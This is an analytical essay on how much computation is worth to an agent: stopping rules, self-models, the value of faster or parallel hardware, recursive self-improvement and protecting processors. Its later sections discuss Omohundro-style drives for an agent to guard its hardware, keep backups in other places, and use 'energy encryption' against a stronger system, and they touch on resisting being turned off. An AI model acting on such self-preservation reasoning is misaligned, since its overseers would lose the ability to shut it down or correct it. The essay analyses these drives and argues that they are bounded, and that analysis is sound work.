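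An agent that knows only its speed and its profile can decide when to stop thinking, but it has no reason to care about any particular machine. The chess robot must also know that its search runs on the chip in its chest, and that the search will slow down if the chip overheats and stop if the power fails. Without this knowledge, it can't work out that losing the chip would make it lose games. This part of the self-model can be crude, since the robot doesn't need to understand transistors to know that it can't search without power.

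Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, describes a much more detailed self-model. The self-improving systems he proposes would have formal models of their own program, the language it was written in, the logic they reason with and the behavior of their hardware. In his account, a system that rewrites its own code has to know exactly what each machine instruction means, but it can estimate performance from experience, such as how fast an algorithm usually runs or how often the computer's small, fast memory holds the data it needs.

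### Learning a performance profile

An agent can learn its performance profile by recording how the quality of its answers improved in the past. *Learning When to Quit* (2021) does this for motion planners, programs that find a path for a robot and keep improving it until something interrupts them. The researchers ran a planner on training problems and recorded its performance profile on each. From these profiles they learned how likely the planner was to move from one level of quality to another, and they used these probabilities to decide when it should stop.

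Extending the current run's curve is simpler and works if the curve is smooth, but a motion planner's curve usually isn't. The planner may spend some time shortening a path around one side of an obstacle and then find a much shorter path around the other side. The agent can't predict this jump from the earlier part of the curve, but it can use past runs to estimate how often such jumps happen.

Researchers have also trained models to predict how long a program will take on a new problem. *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (2012) notes that these methods could in principle help a system decide when to stop. For programs that try to satisfy a set of logical conditions, some researchers have made these predictions while the program is running.

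All these methods rely on new problems resembling old ones. A profile learned on short routes may be inaccurate for long ones, and any profile measured in seconds becomes outdated when the agent moves to a different machine.

### The cost of a wrong self-model

Suppose the agent in the worked example believes it does two steps a second but still does one. It calculates that it should stop after 15.0 seconds, when it expects to have done 30 steps and reached a decision worth 95. By then it has actually done 15 steps, and the decision is worth 77.6. After the loss from delay, it nets 62.7 instead of the 67.0 it could have had.

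The table extends the example to other mistakes about speed. The true speed is one step a second in every row.

| Steps a second the agent believes it does | Stops after | Net value it expects | Net value it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.6 seconds | 94.4 | 32.3 |
| 2 | 15.0 seconds | 80.0 | 62.7 |
| 1 | 23.0 seconds | 67.0 | 67.0 |
| 0.5 | 32.2 seconds | 47.8 | 63.8 |
| 0.1 | 0 seconds | 0 | 0 |

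An agent that misjudges its own speed by a factor of two loses little, because the net value changes slowly near its peak. But an agent that overestimates its speed by a factor of ten loses more than half of the value it could have had, and one that underestimates its speed by the same factor doesn't think at all.

The overconfident agent can easily find its mistake by comparing a clock with a count of its steps. The agent that acts immediately never times its thinking, so it gets no evidence that it has underestimated its speed. It would have to run some computations to learn how fast it is.

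### Deciding how to decide

An agent that consults its self-model to decide how long to think is already spending time on that decision. It could also ask how long to spend on the decision, and so on without end. Lipman describes an apparent inconsistency in assuming that an agent chooses the best method of deciding when it chooses its actions imperfectly because finding the best one is hard. Finding the best method may be even harder. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) illustrates the regress with a person deciding how much to save for retirement. The person could choose an amount, choose among methods of choosing an amount, or choose among ways of picking a method.

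Horvitz and Breese stop at the third level. They divide the total time $t$ into three parts.

$$t = t_e + t_m + t_{mm}$$

Here $t_e$ is the time the agent spends solving the problem, $t_m$ is the time it spends planning how to solve it, and $t_{mm}$ is the time it spends working out how best to divide its time between the two. In their models $t_{mm}$ is a small constant, because the agent only has to put a few numbers into a formula. One of the models has the same form as the worked example. If $t_{mm}$ were 0.01 seconds, their illustrative figure, the agent in the example would lose only 0.01 of its 67.0 points.

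Planning is worth doing when it saves more time than it takes. Suppose each second of planning in the worked example adds half a step per second to the agent's original speed. The agent should then plan for 6.7 seconds and solve for 8.7 seconds, for a net value of 82.3. If a second of planning raised its speed by less than about 4 percent, the agent should skip planning.

The third level needs little computing time because the agent already has a suitable formula and good estimates of the numbers to put into it. The model leaves out the time it took to choose the formula and obtain the estimates.

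In his 2007 talk, Omohundro argued that the regress "bottoms out" because at some point acting has higher expected utility than thinking about acting. He is right that an agent that loses something by delay shouldn't reflect forever. But he doesn't explain how the agent can recognize when to stop, and comparing the two expected utilities takes more computation. Halpern and Pass concede a similar point about their own theory, which assumes that an agent already has probabilities for what its programs will do, although calculating those probabilities also takes computation.

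The agent may not need to find the best time to stop thinking. In the worked example, an agent that thinks for 15 seconds by habit nets 62.7 points, so calculating the best stopping time could gain it at most 4.3 more. If the calculation takes longer than 4.3 seconds, the agent does better to keep its habit. But it can't confirm this without more calculation, so at some level it has to follow a rule it hasn't evaluated. In *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, Lin (2014) takes the problem to be explaining what would make it rational to stop there.

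Lipman answers with a mathematical construction. He starts with the actions open to an agent and adds every method it has of reducing its uncertainty about them. The next round adds the methods of reducing its uncertainty about those methods, and so on. He proved that this process always reaches a set of options to which another round adds nothing, though it sometimes has to continue past an infinite list of rounds, one for each whole number. The agent takes whatever option in this set seems best to it. The rounds are the theorist's way of describing the agent's options completely, and the agent doesn't have to think through them.

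Lipman's result makes it consistent to assume that a limited agent uses the decision procedure that seems best to it. It doesn't show that the procedure will work well, because the agent's view of its options may be badly mistaken. Thorstad also doubts that such an elaborate problem has much to do with real agents, since each further level is harder to solve and the benefits soon diminish.

The Gödel machine, a theoretical design, uses proofs to deal with the regress. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) gives the machine axioms that describe its hardware, the resources each instruction uses, its environment, its goal and its initial code. While one part of the program acts, another searches for a proof that a particular rewrite of the code would give higher utility than keeping the current code. Keeping the current code would mean continuing to search, so the proof must also take into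 account any better rewrites the machine might find later. Schmidhuber therefore says the levels of thinking about thinking collapse into one. Each proof applies to a specific moment, and the machine makes the change only if it has enough time left before then. It can't observe itself completely, because some values in its memory change while it is reading them. It must also ignore any improvement that it can't prove useful, and its proofs can be trusted only if the axioms describe its hardware correctly.

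### Programs that suit their machines

An agent doesn't have to decide how long to think if a designer already has. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, call an agent *bounded-optimal* if it runs the best program for its machine and environment.

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

Here $M$ is the machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs it can run and $V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$ is the expected utility of running program $l$ on it in the environments $\mathbf{E}$. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold any one of $2^{2^{26}}$ programs. Because this number is finite, at least one of the programs must get the best results in tournament chess, counting losses on time. The designer still has to find a good program, and may face a regress in deciding how to look for one, but can do this work before the chess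 clock starts.

Their main example is a machine that must read the postal code on each letter and send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. In a simulation, the designer could choose from 40 neural networks, and the slower networks were more accurate. The best program ran several networks in turn and used the answer of the most accurate one that had finished. At six letters a minute, it did about 7 percent better than the best single network on the same hardware.

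The mail sorter makes good use of its time, but its program doesn't represent the value of a second of computing. In Russell and Subramanian's theory, the utility function describes the designer's problem, and the agent doesn't need to contain it. In the worked example, a designer could install a program that does 23 steps and then acts. It would net 67.0 without a clock or any record of its own performance. On a machine half as fast, it would still do 23 steps, take 46 seconds and net 44.0. An agent that knew its new speed would stop after 32.2 seconds and net 47.8.

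A designer can also have a wrong model of the program. Russell and Subramanian considered a designer who learns both the decision procedures and estimates of their quality from examples. If each procedure is within $\epsilon$ of the best one with the same running time, and each estimate is within $\epsilon_q$ of the truth, the finished program falls short of the best possible one by at most $\epsilon + 2\epsilon_q$. For example, if $\epsilon$ is 1 point and $\epsilon_q$ is 2 points, the shortfall is at most 5 points. They left learning the running times for later work, so this limit doesn't cover an agent or designer who is wrong about how long the procedures take.

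Designers can also build in habits that protect hardware. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger when its battery runs low, as if it valued its power supply. But if someone unplugs the charger, the robot doesn't look for another socket. To find a new way to stay powered, it would generally need a self-model that connected its future cleaning with the electricity supply, and the ability to plan with that model.

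## What faster or larger hardware is worth

An agent that knows its own speed can work out what it would gain by being faster. The agent in the worked example does one step of computation a second and loses 1 point for each second of delay. Its best choice is to think for 23.0 seconds, which gives a net value of 67.0. On a faster machine the same thinking would take less time, so the agent could do more of it before the loss from delay outweighed the benefit.

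### The value of speed

Suppose the machine does $s$ steps a second. After $t$ seconds of thought, the net value is

$$100\,(1 - e^{-st/10}) - t$$

The agent should stop when another second of thought would add only 1 point, which happens when $10s\,e^{-st/10} = 1$. Let $x = e^{-st/10}$ be the fraction of the possible value that the decision still lacks when the agent stops. Then $x = 0.1/s$, and the agent stops after $(10/s)\ln(1/x) = 100x\ln(1/x)$ seconds. Subtracting 1 point per second of delay from the decision's value, $100(1-x)$, gives the best net value at speed $s$.

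$$V^*(s) = 100\,(1 - x + x \ln x), \qquad x = \frac{0.1}{s}$$

The logarithm is negative because $x$ is less than 1, so the last term is the loss from delay. If the machine is so slow that $x$ would be 1 or more, the agent should act at once, and it gets nothing.

| Steps a second | Stops after | Worth of the decision | Net value | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.0 seconds | 90.0 | 67.0 | |
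| 2 | 15.0 seconds | 95.0 | 80.0 | 13.0 |
| 4 | 9.2 seconds | 97.5 | 88.3 | 8.3 |
| 8 | 5.5 seconds | 98.8 | 93.3 | 5.0 |

On a machine twice as fast, the agent could do its usual 23 steps in half the time and save 11.5 points. Doing seven more steps adds the remaining 1.5. An agent designed to always do 23 steps therefore gets most of the benefit of a faster machine without knowing that the machine is faster.

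A machine that is 1 percent faster does the same thinking in about 1 percent less time. The agent now loses 23.0 points to delay, so it would save about 0.23 points. It could also change how many steps it does, but near the best stopping point this hardly affects the net value. For any smooth performance profile, if the agent loses a constant amount per second, a small percentage speed-up is worth that percentage of what the agent now loses to delay. At eight steps a second the agent loses only 5.5 points to delay, so another 1 percent is worth about 0.05 points. Extra speed has no value in a turn-based world, where the agent loses no points by thinking.

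The calculation is different if the agent loses nothing by thinking until a known deadline at 30 seconds. It then uses all 30 seconds whatever its speed, so a faster machine lets it do more steps. Doubling its speed raises the value of its decision from 95.0 to 99.8.

The value of speed grows more slowly than the stakes. Suppose a perfect decision is worth 1,000 points instead of 100, and each second of delay still subtracts 1. The agent then thinks for 46.1 seconds and nets 943.9 points. Doubling its speed adds 24.6 points, less than twice the 13.0 it adds in the original example, although the stakes are ten times as high. The slower agent already makes an excellent decision, so doubling its speed mainly saves time, and each second saved is still worth only 1 point.

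### Agents too slow to think

When each second of delay subtracts 10 points, an agent that does one step a second should act immediately, for a net score of 0. Because it spends no time thinking, a machine 10 percent faster would add only 0.4 points. But doubling its speed adds 15.3 points, the next doubling adds 25.0 and the one after that adds 21.2. An agent that judged the value of speed by trying a slightly faster processor would therefore greatly underestimate it.

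If the agent also has the quick method from the earlier example, whose decisions are worth at most 70, it nets 24.9 at one step a second, and a small speed-up helps immediately. The quick method gains less from each further doubling of speed. At four steps a second it still beats the slow method, 51.8 to 40.3, but at eight the slow method leads, 61.5 to 59.2. An agent that buys faster hardware may therefore have to change how it thinks to get the full benefit.

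### When a faster machine is worth its price

A faster machine can help with many decisions, while the agent may pay for it only once. Suppose that doubling the speed of the agent in the worked example costs 60 points, meaning that the agent gives up 60 points of whatever it values to get the new machine. It gains 13.0 on each decision, so it has recovered 52.2 points after four decisions and 65.2 after five. The purchase pays if the agent has at least five decisions to make. In general, it pays when

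$$H(\Delta - \kappa) > C$$

where $H$ is the number of decisions the agent will make with the machine, $\Delta$ is the gain on each, $\kappa$ is the upkeep per decision and $C$ is the price. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, derives a condition of this form for anything an agent builds or acquires and then has to maintain.

If electricity and repairs cost 3 points per decision, the agent needs six decisions to recover the price. If installing the machine also delays an urgent decision by 20 seconds, the effective price is 80, and the agent needs seven decisions even without upkeep. Decisions it makes before the machine arrives don't count. When the agent doesn't know how many decisions remain, it can use the expected number. Suppose there is no upkeep or installation delay. If there is a four in five chance after each decision that another will follow, the agent can expect five decisions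 in all, which makes the machine just worth buying. A three in four chance gives an expected four decisions, which is too few.

Each further doubling of speed is worth less. If each one costs 60, the second takes eight decisions to recover its cost and the third takes thirteen, so an agent with ten decisions left should double its speed only twice. In this example, the agent already nets 67.0 out of a possible 100, so no machine can add more than 33.0 points to a decision. An agent with one decision left should therefore not pay 60 for any computer, however fast. Compute used for production, such as calculating digits of pi, has no such limit on its value.

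The price also depends on what else the agent could do with the same resources. The chess robot, for example, could spend its money on lessons instead of a processor. If an agent can rent a fast machine for a single decision, it doesn't have to recover the cost over several decisions, and the agent in the example should accept any rent below 13.0.

### One fast processor or many slow ones

A second processor of the same kind doubles an agent's speed only if the agent can divide its thinking evenly between the two. Some computations have to wait for the results of others. The chess robot can examine two moves at once, but it can't compare them until it has examined both.

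Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, used this point to argue that there was a limit to what many processors could achieve together. Amdahl's law gives the speed-up from $N$ processors when a share $p$ of the work can run in parallel and the rest must run in sequence.

$$S(N) = \frac{1}{(1 - p) + p/N}$$

If 90 percent of the work can run in parallel, even an unlimited number of processors makes the whole task at most ten times as fast, because the remaining tenth takes as long as before. The table applies this to the worked example, where each second of delay subtracts 1.

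| Processors | Speed-up | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 67.0 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 78.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 90.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 94.0 |
| No limit | 10.0 | 94.4 |

Going from ten processors to a hundred adds 3.4 points per decision, while replacing the ten with processors twice as fast would add 4.1. Amdahl himself expected smaller gains from adding processors than the table shows. HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015) recounts that he put the sequential share of real programs at about 40 percent, thought programmers might halve that share but would probably never cut it by two-thirds, and concluded that the greatest possible speed-up was between five and seven times.

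Amdahl's law assumes a task of fixed size, but an agent with more processors can instead complete a larger task in the same time. If it has 100 processors and spends a tenth of its time on sequential work, it does about 90 times as much work as it would with one processor. The chess robot could use the extra processors to consider far more positions before each move. How much that improves the move depends on the robot's performance profile, which may already be nearly flat.

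In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2013) describes time as an economic resource that lets events happen one after another. A neuron fires only about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second can take at most about a hundred sequential steps, even though billions of neurons work at once. Faster neurons would raise this limit, but more neurons would not.

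Parallel thinkers also have to communicate. Yudkowsky's example is a chess game that Garry Kasparov played in 1999 against a team of internet volunteers, about five thousand of whom voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its strongest members could have alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky suggests that the volunteers lost much of their combined thinking because they could share it only through speech and argument, whereas AI systems might copy skills directly to one another. He later learned that Kasparov had read the team's discussions during the game, which weakens the evidence.

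AI agents that work together also lose some efficiency to coordination. Sunehag reports Toby Ord's analysis of OpenAI's published results for groups of agents on the SEC-Bench Pro benchmark. To reach the same score as one agent, four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total, and sixteen needed about four times as many. If all the agents work at the same speed and each group splits its tokens evenly, four would finish in about half the time one agent takes, and sixteen in about a quarter. An agent in a hurry could find this worthwhile, but one with plenty of time and a fixed supply of computing would do better to work alone.

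Faster thinking doesn't speed up the rest of an agent's work. If a research robot spends nine hours thinking about an experiment and one hour running it, a faster processor can make the whole job at most ten times as fast. Yudkowsky contrasts astronomy, where doubling the speed of every researcher would mostly lengthen the queue for telescopes, with pure mathematics, where thought is almost the only thing that takes time. He expects an agent in the astronomers' position to put its resources into faster instruments, although building these may take much longer than writing a better program.

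### Memory, and the balance between resources

Memory can take the place of speed. Omohundro points out that a program with more memory can store answers it has already calculated and look them up instead of recalculating them. In the extreme case, it stores every answer it could ever need, which makes it very fast but enormous. Each extra unit of memory generally saves less time than the one before.

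He then asks how to divide a fixed amount of memory between two programs to minimize their total running time. Suppose the first takes $100/m_1$ seconds and the second $400/m_2$ seconds, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the gigabytes each receives, and there are 30 gigabytes to share. With 15 each, they take 33.3 seconds in total. With 10 for the first and 20 for the second, they take 30.0 seconds, the least possible. At that point, another gigabyte would save roughly a second in either program. If it saved more in one than in the other, moving memory to that program would reduce the total.

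When an agent divides a resource among different uses in the best way, a little more of it would raise expected utility by the same amount in any of those uses. Omohundro calls this general rule the *resource balance principle*.

$$\frac{\partial\, EU}{\partial r_1} = \frac{\partial\, EU}{\partial r_2} = \dots = \frac{\partial\, EU}{\partial r_m}$$

Here $r_i$ is the amount allocated to subsystem $i$. Omohundro applies the rule to the time an agent spends learning, proving theorems or compressing data, and then to the design of its hardware, including how many processors it has, how powerful they are, how much memory it has, and how much power and cooling each part gets. He extends the rule to animals, in which a slightly larger heart should bring the same benefit as slightly larger lungs. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) predicts that self-improving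 systems will come to allocate all their physical and computational resources by one universal principle.

The principle explains why an agent may have little use for a faster processor alone. If the agent in the worked example spends half of each second waiting for data from memory, doubling the processor's speed makes it only a third faster overall. It then gains 6.1 points per decision instead of 13.0, and doubling the memory's speed instead would gain it just as much. When resources have different prices, the agent should compare their gains per unit of cost.

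Equal marginal gains reliably indicate the best division only if each subsystem gains less from each further addition. The newspaper company in Conitzer and Sandholm's example did best by spending all six hours of computing on one city, because fewer hours there would have saved it nothing. Memory also comes in modules of fixed size, so exactly equal gains may be impossible. A subsystem that gains too little even from its first unit should get nothing.

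Better algorithms can substitute for better hardware. *Research and Education in Computational Science and Engineering* (2016) compares the gains from each in solving the three-dimensional Poisson equation, which physicists use to calculate gravitational and electric fields. The computing power of a given area of silicon grew about 16 million times, and new algorithms brought a similar improvement over the same period on a grid with 64 points along each side. On finer grids the algorithms brought a larger gain than the hardware, by a factor that grows without limit as the grid gets finer.

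A better algorithm may make an agent want either more hardware or less. Yudkowsky compares this with the Jevons paradox, in which cheaper lighting leads people to spend more on light. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so he argues that our ancestors' brains should have shrunk if better neural algorithms had merely let them do the same thinking with fewer neurons. Their brains grew instead. Both outcomes are possible in the worked example, where an algorithm that makes each step count double has the same effect as doubling the speed. This algorithm reduces the value of the next hardware doubling from 13.0 to 8.3 when delay subtracts 1 point a second, but raises it from 15.3 to 25.0 when delay subtracts 10 points a second.

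### Thinking that improves later thinking

An agent can also use the computer it has to make its later decisions easier. Sunehag's examples include chess programs' endgame tables, which list the result of every position with only a few pieces left. Building such a table takes a great deal of computation, but a program can then look up any of those positions with very little.

Suppose the agent in the worked example always begins with the same ten steps of computation. If it can store their result, it saves 10 seconds, and so 10 points, on every decision. If preparing the result uses 50 points and keeping it up to date uses 2 per decision, the investment condition gives $H(10 - 2) > 50$, and the agent comes out ahead after seven decisions. On a machine twice as fast, the stored result would save only 5 points per decision. An agent that already has the stored result would also gain less from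 a faster machine, 8.0 points instead of 13.0.

The work saved can grow with each new task. In one of Sunehag's examples, a machine reads a string that gets one binary digit longer at each stage, and must output whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. If it starts again at every stage, it does $N(N+3)/2$ units of work over $N$ stages, compared with $2N$ if it stores its last answer and its place in the string. For a hundred stages, that is 5,150 units against 200.

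An aid can also stop being worth its upkeep. Sunehag considers one that saves a unit of work at stages 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and nothing in between. The total saving after $H$ stages is $1 + \lfloor \log_2 H \rfloor$, which is only 10 after a thousand stages. If the aid needs a constant amount of upkeep per stage, however small, the total upkeep eventually exceeds the total saving.

The most ambitious investment is to use thought to improve thought itself. An agent can use its intelligence to find better algorithms or obtain more hardware, and then use the improved version to find further improvements. Yudkowsky argues that the outcome depends on how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. If every unit of improvement leads to $m$ more units, the total from an initial improvement of one unit is

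$$1 + m + m^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-m} \qquad (m < 1)$$

Reinvestment doubles the initial gain when $m$ is 0.5 and multiplies it by ten when $m$ is 0.9. The total keeps growing for as long as $m$ is 1 or more. Yudkowsky compares this with the neutrons in a nuclear reactor. In the first human-made chain reaction, in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more, and the reaction doubled in strength every two minutes until Enrico Fermi's team shut it down.

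The case for a low value of $m$ is that many problems need exponentially more computation for each equal gain in performance. Yudkowsky replies that human evolution doesn't fit this pattern, since human brains are only about four times as large as chimpanzee brains. He concedes that this comparison is weak evidence about the value of more hardware, because most of the difference between the two species probably comes from better algorithms. He expects algorithms to matter more than speed in AI as well. His argument makes large returns plausible, but it doesn't include an estimate of $m$ for any actual system.

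Sunehag proposes a stricter test, in which each system must be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work than its predecessor needed. If an improvement of a given size first takes $w$ steps, and each new system needs at least one step fewer, the work can fall at most $w - 1$ times. After that, the systems would have to make larger improvements to keep passing the test. Sunehag also notes that progress can speed up in calendar time even when each improvement takes more work than the last, if enough people and machines are added.

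Even an agent with high returns on reinvestment has reason to keep improving its thinking only if it expects to make many more decisions, or harder ones on which it still does badly. In the worked example, it could gain at most 33.0 points per decision from any improvement.

### Waiting for a better machine

An agent that expects computers to improve may do better to delay a purchase. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, worked out when this is true in 1999. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, a version of Moore's law, and that a researcher buys one computer and runs a single long calculation on it. If the calculation would take $M$ months on today's machine and the researcher waits $w$ months before buying, it finishes after

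$$T(w) = w + M \cdot 2^{-w/18}$$

months. The best waiting time is

$$w^* = \frac{18}{\ln 2}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{M \ln 2}{18}\right)$$

when this is positive, and otherwise the researcher should start at once. The dividing line is a calculation of $18/\ln 2$ months, or about 26. One that would take 41.2 months today should wait a year. It then takes 26 months on the new machine and finishes 3.25 months earlier than if it had started immediately. By the same formula, a ten-year calculation should wait 40 months and would finish after about five and a half years.

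*Computational Asteroseismology* cites this result after describing how quickly a specialized parallel computer became outdated. Soon after the researchers finished building it, processor speeds quadrupled, and a new machine with 16 processors could have matched it at a lower price. They might still have been right to build when they did, since they were able to use the machine in the meantime.

The advice depends on hardware improving on schedule. *Simulations* (2012) makes the same calculation and warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will eventually fail. *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* (2022) argues that growth is still fast but gradually slowing. If computing power doubled every three years instead of every 18 months, only calculations longer than 52 months would be worth postponing. Recent improvements also favour work that can run in parallel. According to *A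 multimessenger view of galaxies and quasars from now to mid-century* (2018), processor clock speeds levelled off at about 3 gigahertz because faster chips produced too much heat, and later gains came from putting several processors on one chip. By Amdahl's law, a researcher whose calculation has to run mostly in sequence gains little by waiting for chips with more processors.

Waiting is less attractive if the researcher can start now and move the unfinished calculation to a better machine later, because the early work still counts. Waiting also makes no sense for most decisions. The agent in the worked example would lose more by waiting two minutes than a perfect decision is worth. Yudkowsky expects an AI that wants more computing power to spread onto existing hardware, because new generations of chips take too long to arrive.

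### When only relative speed counts

In a competition, the value of speed depends on how fast the competitors are. The chess robot expected a faster processor to raise its share of wins from 60 to 65 percent. If its opponents all bought faster processors too, its share might fall back to 60 percent, and no player would have gained from the purchase.

Suppose two equally fast firms compete for a prize of 100 that goes to whichever acts first, and either can pay 30 to become slightly faster. If neither pays, each wins half the time and expects 50. If only one pays, it gets 70 and the other gets nothing. If both pay, each expects 20. Paying is better for each firm whatever the other does, so both pay and expect 20 instead of 50. The rule for small speed-ups fails here because an advantage of a thousandth of a second can decide who gets the whole prize.

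Cramton, Budish and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, found a race of this kind in financial markets. They studied two investments that follow the S&P 500 index of American shares, a futures contract and an exchange-traded fund. The two prices move together almost perfectly over a minute or longer, but not over a millisecond (Romero 2015, *The Need for (Trading) Speed*). When one price rises, a fast trader can buy the other investment before its price catches up. Between 2005 and 2011, the typical duration of these opportunities fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit from each stayed about the same. Cramton, Budish and Shim write that faster trading "continually raises the bar for how fast one has to be".

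Trading firms spent heavily on speed. In 2010, a new $300 million fiber-optic cable cut the transmission time between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds to 13. Within a few years, firms were using microwaves and lasers to send data even faster. In Cramton and colleagues' model, some firms buy speed to trade at outdated prices, and others buy it to withdraw their own outdated offers in time. Ordinary investors get worse prices as a result. *Rent Seeking by Low-Latency Traders* (2016) found a similar pattern in trading on economic announcements, which had become faster in recent years but not more profitable. The prices of the same two investments reacted to the announcements within five milliseconds.

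Some of this speed may be useful. *Low Latency Trading on Macroeconomic Announcements* (2021) describes the theory as mixed. Some economists argue that traders who can update their offers quickly are less likely to trade at an outdated price, and are therefore more willing to trade.

Exchanges now process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. To make small advantages in speed matter less, Cramton and colleagues proposed that exchanges instead collect orders and hold an auction every tenth of a second. A trader who is one millisecond faster than a rival would then benefit only about one time in a hundred, when news arrived so late in the interval that only the faster trader could get an order in before the auction.

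## What it is worth to keep processors running and undisturbed

A processor helps an agent only while it works. If the processor fails permanently, the agent can't use it for any later decision, so protecting it is worth as much as the agent would otherwise expect to lose. The agent can act on this reason only if it can represent the loss, which agents in some Cartesian models cannot do.

### The decisions at risk

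Suppose the agent in the worked example has 20 decisions left, each with a net value of 67.0. Before each one there is a chance $f$ that its processor fails permanently, and nobody then replaces the processor or takes over the work. The expected number of decisions the agent completes is

$$N(f) = \sum_{k=1}^{20} (1-f)^k = \frac{(1-f)\,\big(1-(1-f)^{20}\big)}{f}$$

The agent can expect to complete 12.2 decisions when the chance of failure is 5 percent and 18.0 when it is 1 percent. Cutting the chance from 5 to 1 percent is therefore worth about 391 points. On a machine twice as fast, where each decision is worth 80.0 points, the same reduction is worth about 467.

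| Chance of failure before each decision | Expected decisions | Total value at one step a second | Total value at two steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.2 | 816.3 | 975.4 |
| 1% | 18.0 | 1,207.4 | 1,442.6 |
| 0% | 20.0 | 1,339.5 | 1,600.4 |

Speed and protection each make the other more valuable. Doubling the speed adds about 159 points when the chance of failure is 5 percent and 235 when it is 1 percent, because an agent that is less likely to fail makes more decisions with the faster machine.

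Protection matters most to an agent with many decisions left. With one decision left, cutting the chance of failure from 5 to 1 percent adds only 2.7 points, while doubling the speed adds 12.4. With 20 left, the protection is worth more than twice as much as doubling the speed.

Removing one danger also makes removing the next more valuable. Cutting the risk from 5 to 4 percent adds 81 points, but cutting it from 1 percent to zero adds 132, because an agent that is likely to survive everything else has more to lose. Even so, an agent that gives up the same amount each time it halves the risk will eventually stop, because each halving adds less than the one before. The first halving from 5 percent adds 221 points and the second adds 139.

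With a 5 percent chance of failure, the agent in the example should give up at most 523 points, even for perfect safety. This doesn't support the conclusion in Omohundro (2007), *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, that most agents will do almost anything to avoid dying. Omohundro assigns the lowest possible utility to any outcome in which the agent dies, but a chess robot that has won 900 games keeps those wins if someone unplugs it and loses only future ones.

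### Destruction and loss of power

A fire can destroy a machine and everything stored on it. An agent that has backed up its program and data can resume on new hardware, and can do so at once if a second machine is ready. Omohundro expects agents to strengthen their hardware and to spread their information across several places, because damage usually affects only one.

Suppose the agent keeps a spare machine with the same 5 percent chance of failure, and replaces any broken machine before the next decision. If 3 of those 5 percentage points come from fires that destroy the whole room, a spare in the same room is worth about 168 points, because the chance that both machines fail is still just over 3 percent. A spare in another city fails independently, so both machines fail only one time in 400, and the spare is worth about 489 points.

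The agent may have to choose between safety and speed. If it can afford either the distant spare or a single processor that is twice as fast and just as likely to fail, it should buy the faster processor when it has six or fewer decisions left, and the spare otherwise. If it can divide its spending more finely, it can weigh protection against speed using Omohundro's resource balance principle.

A power cut leaves the processor intact but stops it and wipes its working memory. A battery can keep the agent thinking. The agent can also save its progress at intervals, although saving takes time. If each save takes $c$ seconds and the power fails every $M$ seconds on average, an agent that saves every $T$ seconds loses roughly this share of its working time:

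$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{T}{2M}$$

The term $c/T$ is the fraction of time the agent spends saving. The other term is the fraction it spends redoing lost work, since a power cut destroys half an interval's work on average. The total is smallest when $T = \sqrt{2cM}$. If a save takes 2 seconds and the power fails every 10,000 seconds, the agent should save every 200 seconds, and it loses about 2 percent of its time to saving and redoing work.

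Someone may also take an agent's energy deliberately. In his 2007 talk, Omohundro suggested that a weak system could defend itself by "energy encryption", which means scrambling its stored energy so that only it can unscramble it. If a stronger system seized the store, the weaker one would throw away the key, leaving the energy useless to the attacker. The attacker would do better to trade. This deters only an attacker who knows about the scheme and wants the energy, so it would not help the chess robot against a roboticist who wants to turn it off.

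### Slowdowns and silent errors

Other programs on the same machine can slow an agent down without stopping it. If they take half the processor's time, the agent in the worked example drops to half a step a second, and its net value falls from 67.0 to 47.8 per decision. If it doesn't notice the slowdown and still thinks for 23.0 seconds, its net value falls to 45.3. The agent would have reason to reserve part of the machine if the reservation costs less than the value it would otherwise lose.

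A reservation can be valuable even if it doesn't raise the agent's average speed. Suppose that on a shared machine the agent runs at half a step a second for half of its decisions and one and a half steps a second for the rest, and always knows which speed it has. It averages 61.5 points per decision, compared with 67.0 if a reservation gives it a steady one step a second. But when delay subtracts 10 points a second, the shared machine is better. The agent averages 3.2 points there and nothing at the steady speed, because on the shared machine it can sometimes think fast enough to benefit.

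A fault can also leave a processor running at full speed but make its results wrong. *TrainSDC* (2026) describes *silent data corruption* as a hardware fault that produces an incorrect result without any error signal. Google, Meta and Alibaba have observed it at scale, according to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), and it caused 1.4 percent of the unexpected processor interruptions while Meta was training its language model Llama 3. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) reports that Meta found it in about one machine in a thousand.

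Suppose such errors make 2 percent of the agent's decisions worthless. A correct decision is worth 90.0 points, so the agent loses an average of 1.8 points per decision. Running every computation twice on the same processor would double the time it takes and lose the agent about 19 points per decision, far more than it loses to the errors. It might also miss a fault that produces the same wrong answer both times. A check that takes one second and catches nine errors in ten is a better choice. When the check finds an error, the agent can spend another 23 seconds getting the right answer, which leaves it 67 points better off. That averages 1.2 points per decision, slightly more than the 1 point the agent loses by checking. If a wrong decision instead did 500 points of damage, the same check would bring a net gain of 9.2 points per decision.

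Errors are easiest to fix before later work depends on them. *TrainSDC* notes that some errors fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and do lasting damage. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) describes a method that effectively limits the damage by looking for harmful updates and repeating the most recent training step when it finds one.

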